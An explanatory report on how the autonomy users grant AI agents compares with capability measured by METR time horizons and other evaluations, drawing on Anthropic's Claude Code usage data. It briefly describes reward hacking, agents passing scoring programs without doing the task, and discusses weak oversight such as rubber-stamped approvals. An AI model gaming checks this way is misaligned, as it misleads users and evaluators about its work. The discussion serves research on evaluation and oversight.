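# How quickly the autonomy granted to AI agents catches up with what they can do

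## Capability, autonomy and the gap between them

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making purchases. Researchers test how long and difficult a task agents can finish alone, and the results have risen steeply. Most users let agents attempt less than that without supervision. How soon agents change the economy or could do serious harm depends on both what they can do and what people let them do.

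Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, shows the gap between capability and autonomy. At the start of 2026 it could run on the model Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that this model succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer around five hours. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do.) Yet Claude Code's default settings required the user to approve each action, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026). If a programmer gave it a five-hour job under those settings, the agent would stop at its first command and wait for approval.

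An agent's *demonstrated capability* is what it has shown it can do in an evaluation, at a stated success rate. Here that is a five-hour task at a 50% success rate, a figure METR calls the model's time horizon. Its *granted autonomy* is what a user or organisation lets it do without approving each step, which here is close to nothing. The *gap* is the difference between the two at one moment, measured in the same unit. The *lag* is the gap expressed as time, meaning how long ago agents could first do what users now let them do.

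An agent with a five-hour horizon at a 50% success rate fails at half of its five-hour tasks. Someone who cannot tolerate failures has to limit it to the much shorter tasks at which it rarely fails. So a wide gap between the 50% horizon and the autonomy users grant does not prove that they are too cautious.

Anthropic compares METR's five hours with the longest stretches that Claude Code works without stopping, about 42 minutes, but warns that the figures are not directly comparable. The five hours are how long a human would need for the work, while the 42 minutes are clock time for a machine that may work much faster, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure the gap between capability and autonomy. A proper comparison would use the time a human would need for the tasks that users hand over unsupervised.

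The gap can also grow while the lag stays the same. Suppose the longest task agents can do doubles every seven months, the rate that OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) cites from METR. A team that allows its agent tasks of up to 75 minutes when agents can do five-hour tasks is two doublings behind, a lag of fourteen months. Seven months later, agents can do ten-hour tasks and the team allows tasks of up to two and a half hours. The lag is still fourteen months, but the gap has grown from 3¾ hours to 7½.

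The frontier has moved well past five hours. Cotra gives about twelve hours, with an error range of 5.3 to 66 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By November 2026, METR's researchers were describing capabilities as still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

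The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic about models that direct their own processes and tool use. A definition based only on tool use, which Anthropic adopted for its measurements, is better for studying the gap. If independence were part of the definition, a coding agent that asks before every command might not count as an agent, and the most closely supervised systems would drop out of the comparison.

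### What a user grants

Granted autonomy has several parts, and a user can be generous with one and strict with another. One part is the set of permitted actions: the tools, accounts and systems that the agent can reach. Some writers treat this as separate from autonomy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it the "action space" and reserves "autonomy" for how independently the agent acts within it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly distinguishes agency from autonomy. Its example of low agency and high autonomy is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision. The distinction is sound, but the user grants both, and withholding a password restrains an agent as surely as requiring approvals does.

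Duration, the time an agent works before it stops or someone stops it, is the easiest part to measure. Stakes and reversibility are harder, and they differ, since nobody can unsend an email to a customer but most such emails matter little. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, contrasts an agent that commits changes to a code repository, where a programmer can restore the earlier version, with one that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process. As *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out, reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A backup makes deleting a database reversible, whoever approved the deletion, so an organisation can make a grant of autonomy safer without changing the agent or the approval rules.

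Systems also differ in when a human steps in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval checkpoints, monitoring while the agent runs, and review of its work in batches. Each has a weakness. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command. Someone who reviews the work afterwards is too late to prevent anything irreversible. Products mix these methods. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 agents and found that command-line coding tools ask before they edit files or run commands, while several browser agents ask only at risky steps such as logins and payments. Five of the 30 offered a mode for watching critical actions live.

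No single number ranks all these combinations. One agent might be able to change a company's live customer database but need approval for every query, while another works unsupervised all night in a sealed test environment. Which has more autonomy depends on which aspect of autonomy one compares. Measuring the gap in hours of task length leaves out most of these differences, and a team might close the gap for test code while keeping it large for payments.

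### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues combine much of this in one scale based on the user's role. They keep the model, tools and computer fixed, give the agent the same request each time (explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release) and vary only the user's role.

| User's role | How the request proceeds | Example system, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
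| Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on demand | Microsoft Copilot |
| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it; they divide the work, and the user can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator (despite its name) |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences | Gemini Deep Research |
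| Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | Devin, a coding agent |
| Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its log or switch it off | The AI Scientist, a system that automates research |

The step from consultant to approver is subtle. An agent at the consultant level asks the user what a report should look like, while one at the approver level picks a format itself and asks the user to approve it.

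Feng and colleagues require approval before each action at the operator level, so a programmer who must approve every command is not an "approver" on this scale. But an operator also does the planning, and a coding agent can plan a five-hour job by itself, so the default Claude Code of early 2026 does not fit a single level. Real products often span several levels, and Staufer and colleagues place HubSpot's Breeze, a builder of business agents, at the first three while a user is designing an agent and at the fifth once a change in a database can trigger that agent without anyone present.

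Feng and colleagues use the scale to argue that autonomy is a design decision, separable from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run freely on narrow, simple tasks. The worked example supports this argument, since the agent's abilities are the same in every row of the table.

Capability and autonomy are still connected, even though they can be separated. Zheng and colleagues treat capability as an upper bound on the autonomy an organisation should allow, and they criticise the five roles for providing no way to assess capability or consequences. Their own framework rates capability and autonomy on separate five-step scales. They apply it to two systems in use at ExxonMobil, both given autonomy one step below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run unsupervised, but a person approves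 the consequential steps because a bad repair can corrupt the systems that depend on the data. The other advises oil-field engineers but takes no action itself, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment size once the part is down the well. Zheng and colleagues call the gap between capability and autonomy "a deliberate governance choice".

The gap can also be negative, meaning that the user has granted the agent more autonomy than it can handle. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a system may receive broad permissions while performing poorly on extended tasks.

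Feng and colleagues propose a test that would put both capability and autonomy on their scale. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts its tasks alone. If it misses a set pass rate, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. They offer this as a way to find an agent's autonomy level, but it seems closer to a measure of capability, since it finds the least help the agent needs to succeed, and a developer may well insist on more. That would make it quite useful for measuring the gap. If an agent passes with an approver but its users all work as collaborators, the gap is two levels.

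Anthropic disagrees with the design view on whether the developer alone determines how much autonomy an agent exercises. It describes that autonomy as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". Both accounts fit the coding agent, because Anthropic chose the default but programmers can change it. Those who keep it may have judged it suitable or may never have opened the settings.

### Non-use, shallow use and held-back agents

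People who say that AI can do more than it is used for can mean three things. Some people do not use AI at all, others use it only for simple tasks, and others use agents for serious work but give them little autonomy.

OpenAI uses the phrase "capability overhang" mainly to describe shallow use of AI. Its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture from them. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* instead defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and how typical users use them. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, made the same complaint, that powerful tools are used in a relatively shallow way.

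OpenAI measures depth of use by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model generates while working out an answer. Heavy users use about seven times as many as typical users. OpenAI acknowledges that this measure does not capture the limit of what the tools can do. The heise online article *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* also objects that the measure equates heavier reasoning with productivity and that more use would mainly benefit OpenAI.

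Anthropic's "deployment overhang" is about agents that people already use, and means that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. A lawyer who uses a chatbot only to polish emails adds to OpenAI's overhang but not to Anthropic's, because the lawyer isn't using an agent. An engineer who runs an agent all day on hard problems, and reads every change before accepting it, adds to Anthropic's overhang but would probably count as a heavy user in OpenAI's figures. The two ideas overlap where OpenAI urges people to move from asking questions to delegating work, since delegating is the first step in granting autonomy. But the remedies differ. Cheaper access may bring in people who don't use AI, and training may help the lawyer. The engineer needs a reason to trust work that nobody has read, or an easier way to check it.

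The gap between what AI agents can do and the autonomy people grant them is a matter of technology diffusion. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines four terms for describing this process. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* is the development of products and applications that people can use. *Adoption* is the decision of an individual, team or firm to use a technology, and *diffusion* is the wider social process through which adoption rises.

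For a coding agent, the methods behind the model are invention, and the product around it, including its approval prompts, is innovation. A software team adopts the agent on the day it decides to use it, but most of the gap between capability and autonomy opens later, so a count of adopters will miss it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so seldom that it came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Diffusion therefore has to include deeper use by people who have already adopted the technology, and granting an agent more autonomy is one form of deeper use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades. Autonomy can also rise without any new invention. A better undo button, for example, is an innovation that may lead a team to stop approving each edit.

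### Two hard cases

Suppose a programmer switches on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking permission, and leaves. Twenty minutes later the agent stops to ask which of two designs to follow. By the definition above, the programmer has granted just as much autonomy as before, because the agent had permission to continue, but the agent has exercised less of it. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how far an agent is *designed* to operate without its user. They would probably score this agent lower, since Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Anthropic acknowledges some awkwardness here, remarking that stopping to ask is in a sense a form of agency.

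The reason an agent stops helps to sort such cases. An agent that asks for a missing password has reached the limit of what the user permits. If an agent asks because the instructions were vague, more permission would not have helped. If it cannot go on without advice, it is limited by its capability.

Suppose another programmer keeps the default but presses "approve" at every prompt without reading it. Although this user has formally granted no autonomy, the agent has in effect the same freedom as under auto-approve, only with delays. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" among approvers, and they note that an agent is about as risky as one that needs no approval if a simple approval is the only safeguard against a risky result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* concludes that tests of oversight should measure whether people detect errors and intervene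 well, "not merely the presence of an approval widget". An approval should count as a limit on autonomy only if the person would refuse a bad request, which could be tested by inserting a few bad requests.

Both cases make users look more restrictive than they are. When an agent stops on its own, records of how long agents run make it look as if the user held it back. When a user approves actions without reading them, records of settings show close supervision. The opposite error occurs when a programmer turns on auto-approve but watches the screen, ready to interrupt, because the settings show full autonomy while a human is still supervising.

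## What evaluations show that agents can do

Measuring the gap between capability and autonomy requires a figure for each. The most widely quoted capability figure is METR's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it to express what AI systems can do in a unit people already understand, the time a human expert needs for the same task.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which reanalyses the results for METR's suite of 228 tasks, gives "Implement this function" as a typical example.

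Next, METR measures how long humans take to do the tasks. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. According to Nguyen and Fithian, there are usually about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

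The agents then attempt the same tasks from the same instructions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task. Software and staff flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and human reviewers rescore those runs where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve for each AI model, which predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

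logit(p) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). The number α reflects the model's overall ability, and β reflects how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

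Doing many short tasks in a row does not give an agent a long time horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

An agent with a two-hour horizon reliably completes some two-hour tasks and reliably fails others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Retrying a failed task therefore seldom works, but a user who has learned which tasks suit the agent can hand over longer ones than one would expect from its horizon.

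### How far horizons have risen

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in a revision that METR published in January 2026, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The revision enlarged the task suite from 170 tasks to 228, which changed the scores of existing models. GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6.

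The revision also made progress look faster. The seven-month doubling time often quoted from METR covers the whole period from 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days.

By May 2026 the suite had few tasks left that were hard for the most capable models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had just 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured how long humans took on only five of them.

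The update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026 adds tasks that would take humans far longer than the earlier ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities continued to grow exponentially but that models performed less well on tasks that call for judgment. It gives the doubling time on the earlier plot as four months. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the essay on AI as a normal technology, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

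Agents continue to improve at work that can be checked. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Training methods probably explain part of the difference between how agents perform on checkable work and on work that requires judgment. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

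Nguyen and Fithian dispute METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They fitted a more flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve scored better than the standard one on all twelve measures of predictive accuracy they tried. Because the fitting doesn't use release dates, they accept that growth is exponential. But they doubt the method will extend easily beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks, since nothing guarantees that difficulty will keep rising with human time.

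The human times are another weak point, because METR treats them as exact and leaves out failed attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

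The growth rate is fairly reliable, but any single horizon estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Choosing a different success rate changes the estimate by much more than that.

### What a higher success rate costs

A user who needs fewer failures has to keep the agent to shorter tasks, and the fitted curve shows how much shorter. At a success rate of 50% the logit is zero, so α equals β × log2(t_50). Substituting this into the equation and solving for the task length gives

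t_p = t_50 × 2^(−logit(p)/β)

where t_p is the horizon at success rate p. Two points on the curve are enough to find β. For GPT-5, METR gives 137 minutes at 50%. Its report on the model put the 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as the LessWrong user tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025).

A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which is a logit (the natural logarithm of the odds) of 1.386. The 80% horizon is 5.48 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or 2.45 halvings, so β is 1.386 divided by 2.45, or about 0.565. A success rate of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, a logit of 4.595. Dividing that by 0.565 gives about 8.1 halvings, which takes the 50% horizon of 137 minutes down to a 99% horizon of about half a minute.

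| Required success rate | Failures | GPT-5's horizon on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 1 in 5 | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 1 in 20 | just under 4 minutes |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | about 30 seconds |

The last rows are extrapolations, and METR does not publish 99% horizons. METR would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure a 99% horizon well, and very short tasks are harder to design and to time on humans. Defects in the tests could also affect the result. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring program that rejects correct answers, even a perfect agent cannot score above 99%.

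The 99% horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a set of mathematical problems, treats the logistic curve as a convenient form, not as a description of how models fail. It also tries a curve on which success decays exponentially with the time a task takes humans. An exponential curve through GPT-5's 50% point gives a 99% horizon of two minutes, four times the logistic figure, but it fits GPT-5 less well because it puts the 80% horizon at 44 minutes instead of 25. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found adds further uncertainty. If tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, a small change in the required success rate can move the permitted length from one end of that range to the other. The half-minute figure is therefore best read as roughly a minute, and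 certainly not an hour.

In reply to people who want stricter thresholds, METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If all models share one slope, β, this follows from the formula, which then gives every model the same ratio between its 50% and 99% horizons. Nguyen and Fithian report that a shared β predicts results better than separate ones on nearly all their measures. On this view, requiring a 99% success rate delays the use of agents but does not rule it out. With GPT-5's slope, the delay is about eight doublings of the horizon, or nearly three years at 131 days each.

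### Why scores overstate what users can delegate

METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work. They are self-contained and have stated criteria for success. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original study. The people METR timed started each task without background, like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the project would finish sooner, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace eight hours of that employee's work.

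Automatic scoring also overstates what agents can do. A program can check whether code passes a set of tests, but a colleague might still send back code that passes. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it scored their work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

Agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's reviewers look for such runs, and its January revision changed or removed some tasks that were too easy to game. The published horizons should therefore contain few false successes, but a user who leaves an agent alone has no reviewers and may mistake a false success for a real one.

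A test also has no real consequences. METR records each run as a success or a failure, so an agent that stops with an error message gets the same score as one that deletes the files it was supposed to repair. For someone deciding what to delegate, the difference between those two failures can matter more than the failure rate.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the part of the system that runs finished models. An average success rate would be a poor guide for a manager there, who could reasonably hand over the checks but keep the inference code under review.

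Naam (2026) used the same data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmark horizons are badly misleading. For the same models at 80% success, Naam found METR-style estimates 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The size of these ratios is doubtful. Naam reconstructed the METR time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, instead of using METR's measurements, and the longest reconstructed horizons are in the range where METR considers its own suite unreliable. Naam also responds to the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. But even a tenth of the difference would be large. The OpenAI figures also suggest that shortening a task improves reliability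 less in real work than in tests. Tasks had to be ten to twenty times shorter for success to rise from roughly 50% to 80%, compared with five and a half times shorter for GPT-5 on METR's suite.

The Remote Labor Index avoids several of these problems by using freelance projects and human judges. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built it to measure how far benchmark gains carry over into economic value. It contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

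In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, about twice the rate of the next best model. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026. Agents are improving fast on messy work too, but a client who used the newest one for such projects would still get inferior work more than half the time, and would have to check every delivery to find out whether it was acceptable.

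Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result on a smaller scale. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard the group sets for its employees.

There is much less evidence for most occupations. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 43 agent benchmarks to the American labour market. They found the tests heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples came from management, and 0.3% came from legal work. They think benchmark designers favour fields where tasks are easy to specify and answers are easy to verify. A law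 firm that gives agents little autonomy may not be lagging behind demonstrated capability, because few evaluations have shown what agents can do in legal work.

### How much of the gap is required reliability

Suppose that an agent has a five-hour horizon at 50% and its fitted curve has the same slope as GPT-5's. Its 80% horizon is then 55 minutes, its 95% horizon eight minutes and its 99% horizon about one minute. If a team lets this agent attempt tasks of up to 75 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, the curve predicts that it will fail about one in four of the longest tasks, which is a high failure rate for unsupervised work.

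The reliability users require can therefore explain why agents' capability is about 5 times the autonomy they are given when users accept an 80% success rate, and nearly 300 times when users need 99%. The difference between tests and real work widens the gap further. Users' demand for a success rate that agents reach only on short tasks may explain much of the apparent gap, and perhaps all of it for costly or irreversible actions.

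Some restrictions may still be unreasonable. A programmer who has good tests and can undo changes may need an agent to succeed only 80% of the time. Users also learn which jobs an agent handles well, and a time horizon doesn't reflect this because it is based on averages. An agent that always succeeds at a certain kind of two-hour task deserves more freedom there than the curve implies. Six successes in six runs are weak evidence of such reliability, though, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 53% chance of the same result. Reluctance is the more likely explanation when someone limits an agent to very short tasks in a field where it has a long record of success and mistakes are easy to find and reverse.

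## How much autonomy users grant in practice

By mid-2026, a large share of programmers no longer decided whether to allow each action their coding agents took. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips these requests. About 62% of users had tried that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

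In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a standing rule letting Claude Code run some shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules are much broader than they look. A typical one allows any command that starts with "python", which lets the agent do almost anything by writing a Python program for it.

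Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. The few requests they refused may still have been the ones that mattered.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A separate automated classifier now checks each action in the user's place and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Users who had never changed the setting therefore granted more autonomy without deciding to.

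*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the previous default. Part of this increase is automatic, because every permission request under the previous default was an interruption. Vorwerck published the figure a week before the default changed, so it probably reflects people who had chosen auto mode or whose employers had chosen it for them.

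Even keen users insist on checking some actions themselves. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who uses auto mode for all his coding and once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he checks each review before it goes out. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto verifies every action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health does not let Claude message other people without approval. Anthropic picked these customers for publicity, but their exceptions make sense because mistakes there would affect other people or live systems.

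### The February 2026 study

The most detailed evidence on granted autonomy comes from the study Anthropic published in February 2026, when Claude Code still asked users for each approval by default. The researchers could follow whole Claude Code sessions and see how long the agent worked, when users interrupted it and how habits changed with experience. They also used data from the public API, through which other companies build products on Claude. This data covered thousands of customers in many fields, but it showed only individual tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email), which the researchers could not join into sessions. Privacy constraints kept them from inspecting the material by hand, so they used Claude to classify it.

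Anthropic measured Claude Code's work in turns. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this happened because the number of users doubled by mid-February, which changed the mix of users, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

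Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with beginners checking actions beforehand and experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Some of the rise in interruptions follows from the settings, because a user who has turned off permission requests can stop a bad action only by interrupting. Anthropic adds that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

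Claude often stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to get diagnostic information or test results, and 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Another 12% were for missing credentials or access and 11% were to request approval, so fewer than a quarter had to do with permission.

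The API sample contained 998,481 tool calls. Around 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls. Human involvement fell from 87% of tool calls for work like editing a line of code to 67% for harder work like writing a compiler. Anthropic thinks that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

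The true rates of human involvement are probably lower than these figures, which Anthropic treats as upper bounds. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, for example when an agent was screening a message that a person had written. But the figures could also leave out some oversight, because a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. A sample of tool calls also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls per job, as coding agents do. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field made up more than a few per cent.

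Claude also scored the actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Few groups of actions scored high on both, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest were security tests. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. That risk score seems strangely low unless the trades were simulated, and Anthropic could not tell whether they were. It recommends using the scores only to compare actions.

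Anthropic found that the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled.

### Does the study show an overhang?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that existing models were capable of more autonomy than they exercised. Its main argument is that the length of the longest turns rose smoothly. If it depended only on the model, it should have jumped whenever a better model came out, so other things must have been changing, such as users' trust or the ambition of their projects.

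Turns could have lengthened smoothly even if agents had no unused capability. Anthropic lists improvements to Claude Code itself among the possible causes of longer turns, and says the product gets more efficient every day. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, so if engineers improve the software a little each week, the agent's capability also rises smoothly. A modest jump from a new model could also be hard to see, because users switch to it gradually and the published curve is a seven-day average.

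Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* did find a jump. It examined Claude Code use in the spring of 2026 among customers of Jellyfish, which sells engineering metrics. With Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile of run length stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90. Jellyfish Research suggests that users explore what a new model can do until they reach a stable range. The spike counts against the claim that growth is smooth across releases, but it also supports Anthropic's broader point, because the longest runs did not stay longer with the better model.

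Neither reading easily explains why the longest turns also got shorter after mid-January. Claude did not get worse that month. If holidays and an influx of new users can shorten the longest turns, a change in who was using the product, and for what, could also have lengthened them in the autumn.

The internal figures are even less conclusive. Staff intervened less while Claude succeeded more, as one would expect if the agent had improved and needed less help. In that case, autonomy rose along with capability, and the gap between them may not have changed. Anthropic's employees are also unusual users. In an earlier study of its engineers, Anthropic describes their position as privileged, with early access to the newest tools.

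Anthropic calls turn duration "an imperfect proxy for autonomy" and points out that a faster model shortens turns. Its Fast Mode for Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as fast as usual, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would take 18 minutes with the same autonomy. Waiting lengthens turns. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process, and another that woke every ten minutes to check on something and produced no output.

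Turn duration also doesn't account for agents working in parallel. If thirty agents each run for ten minutes, they do five hours of work in total, but no turn lasts longer than ten minutes. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford researchers, provides an independent check on several of these numbers. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their agents' logs. In all three sets of Claude Code data, nearly all turns are short and a very few are long.

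| Users and period | Median turn | 99.9th percentile | Turns interrupted by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interactive users, October 2025 to January 2026 | About 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes at the peak | 5% to 9%, rising with experience |
| Customers of an engineering-metrics company, spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes | Not measured |
| Open-source developers who publish their logs, February to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes | 3.5% to 5.2% |

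The one-minute median in the middle row is partly an artefact, because Jellyfish Research's formula cannot give a turn shorter than a minute. In the Stanford data, Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic found the opposite. The two teams may have counted different things. Baumann and colleagues' example of such a stop is Claude using a dedicated question tool, while Anthropic had Claude classify why each turn ended, which would also count questions asked in ordinary text.

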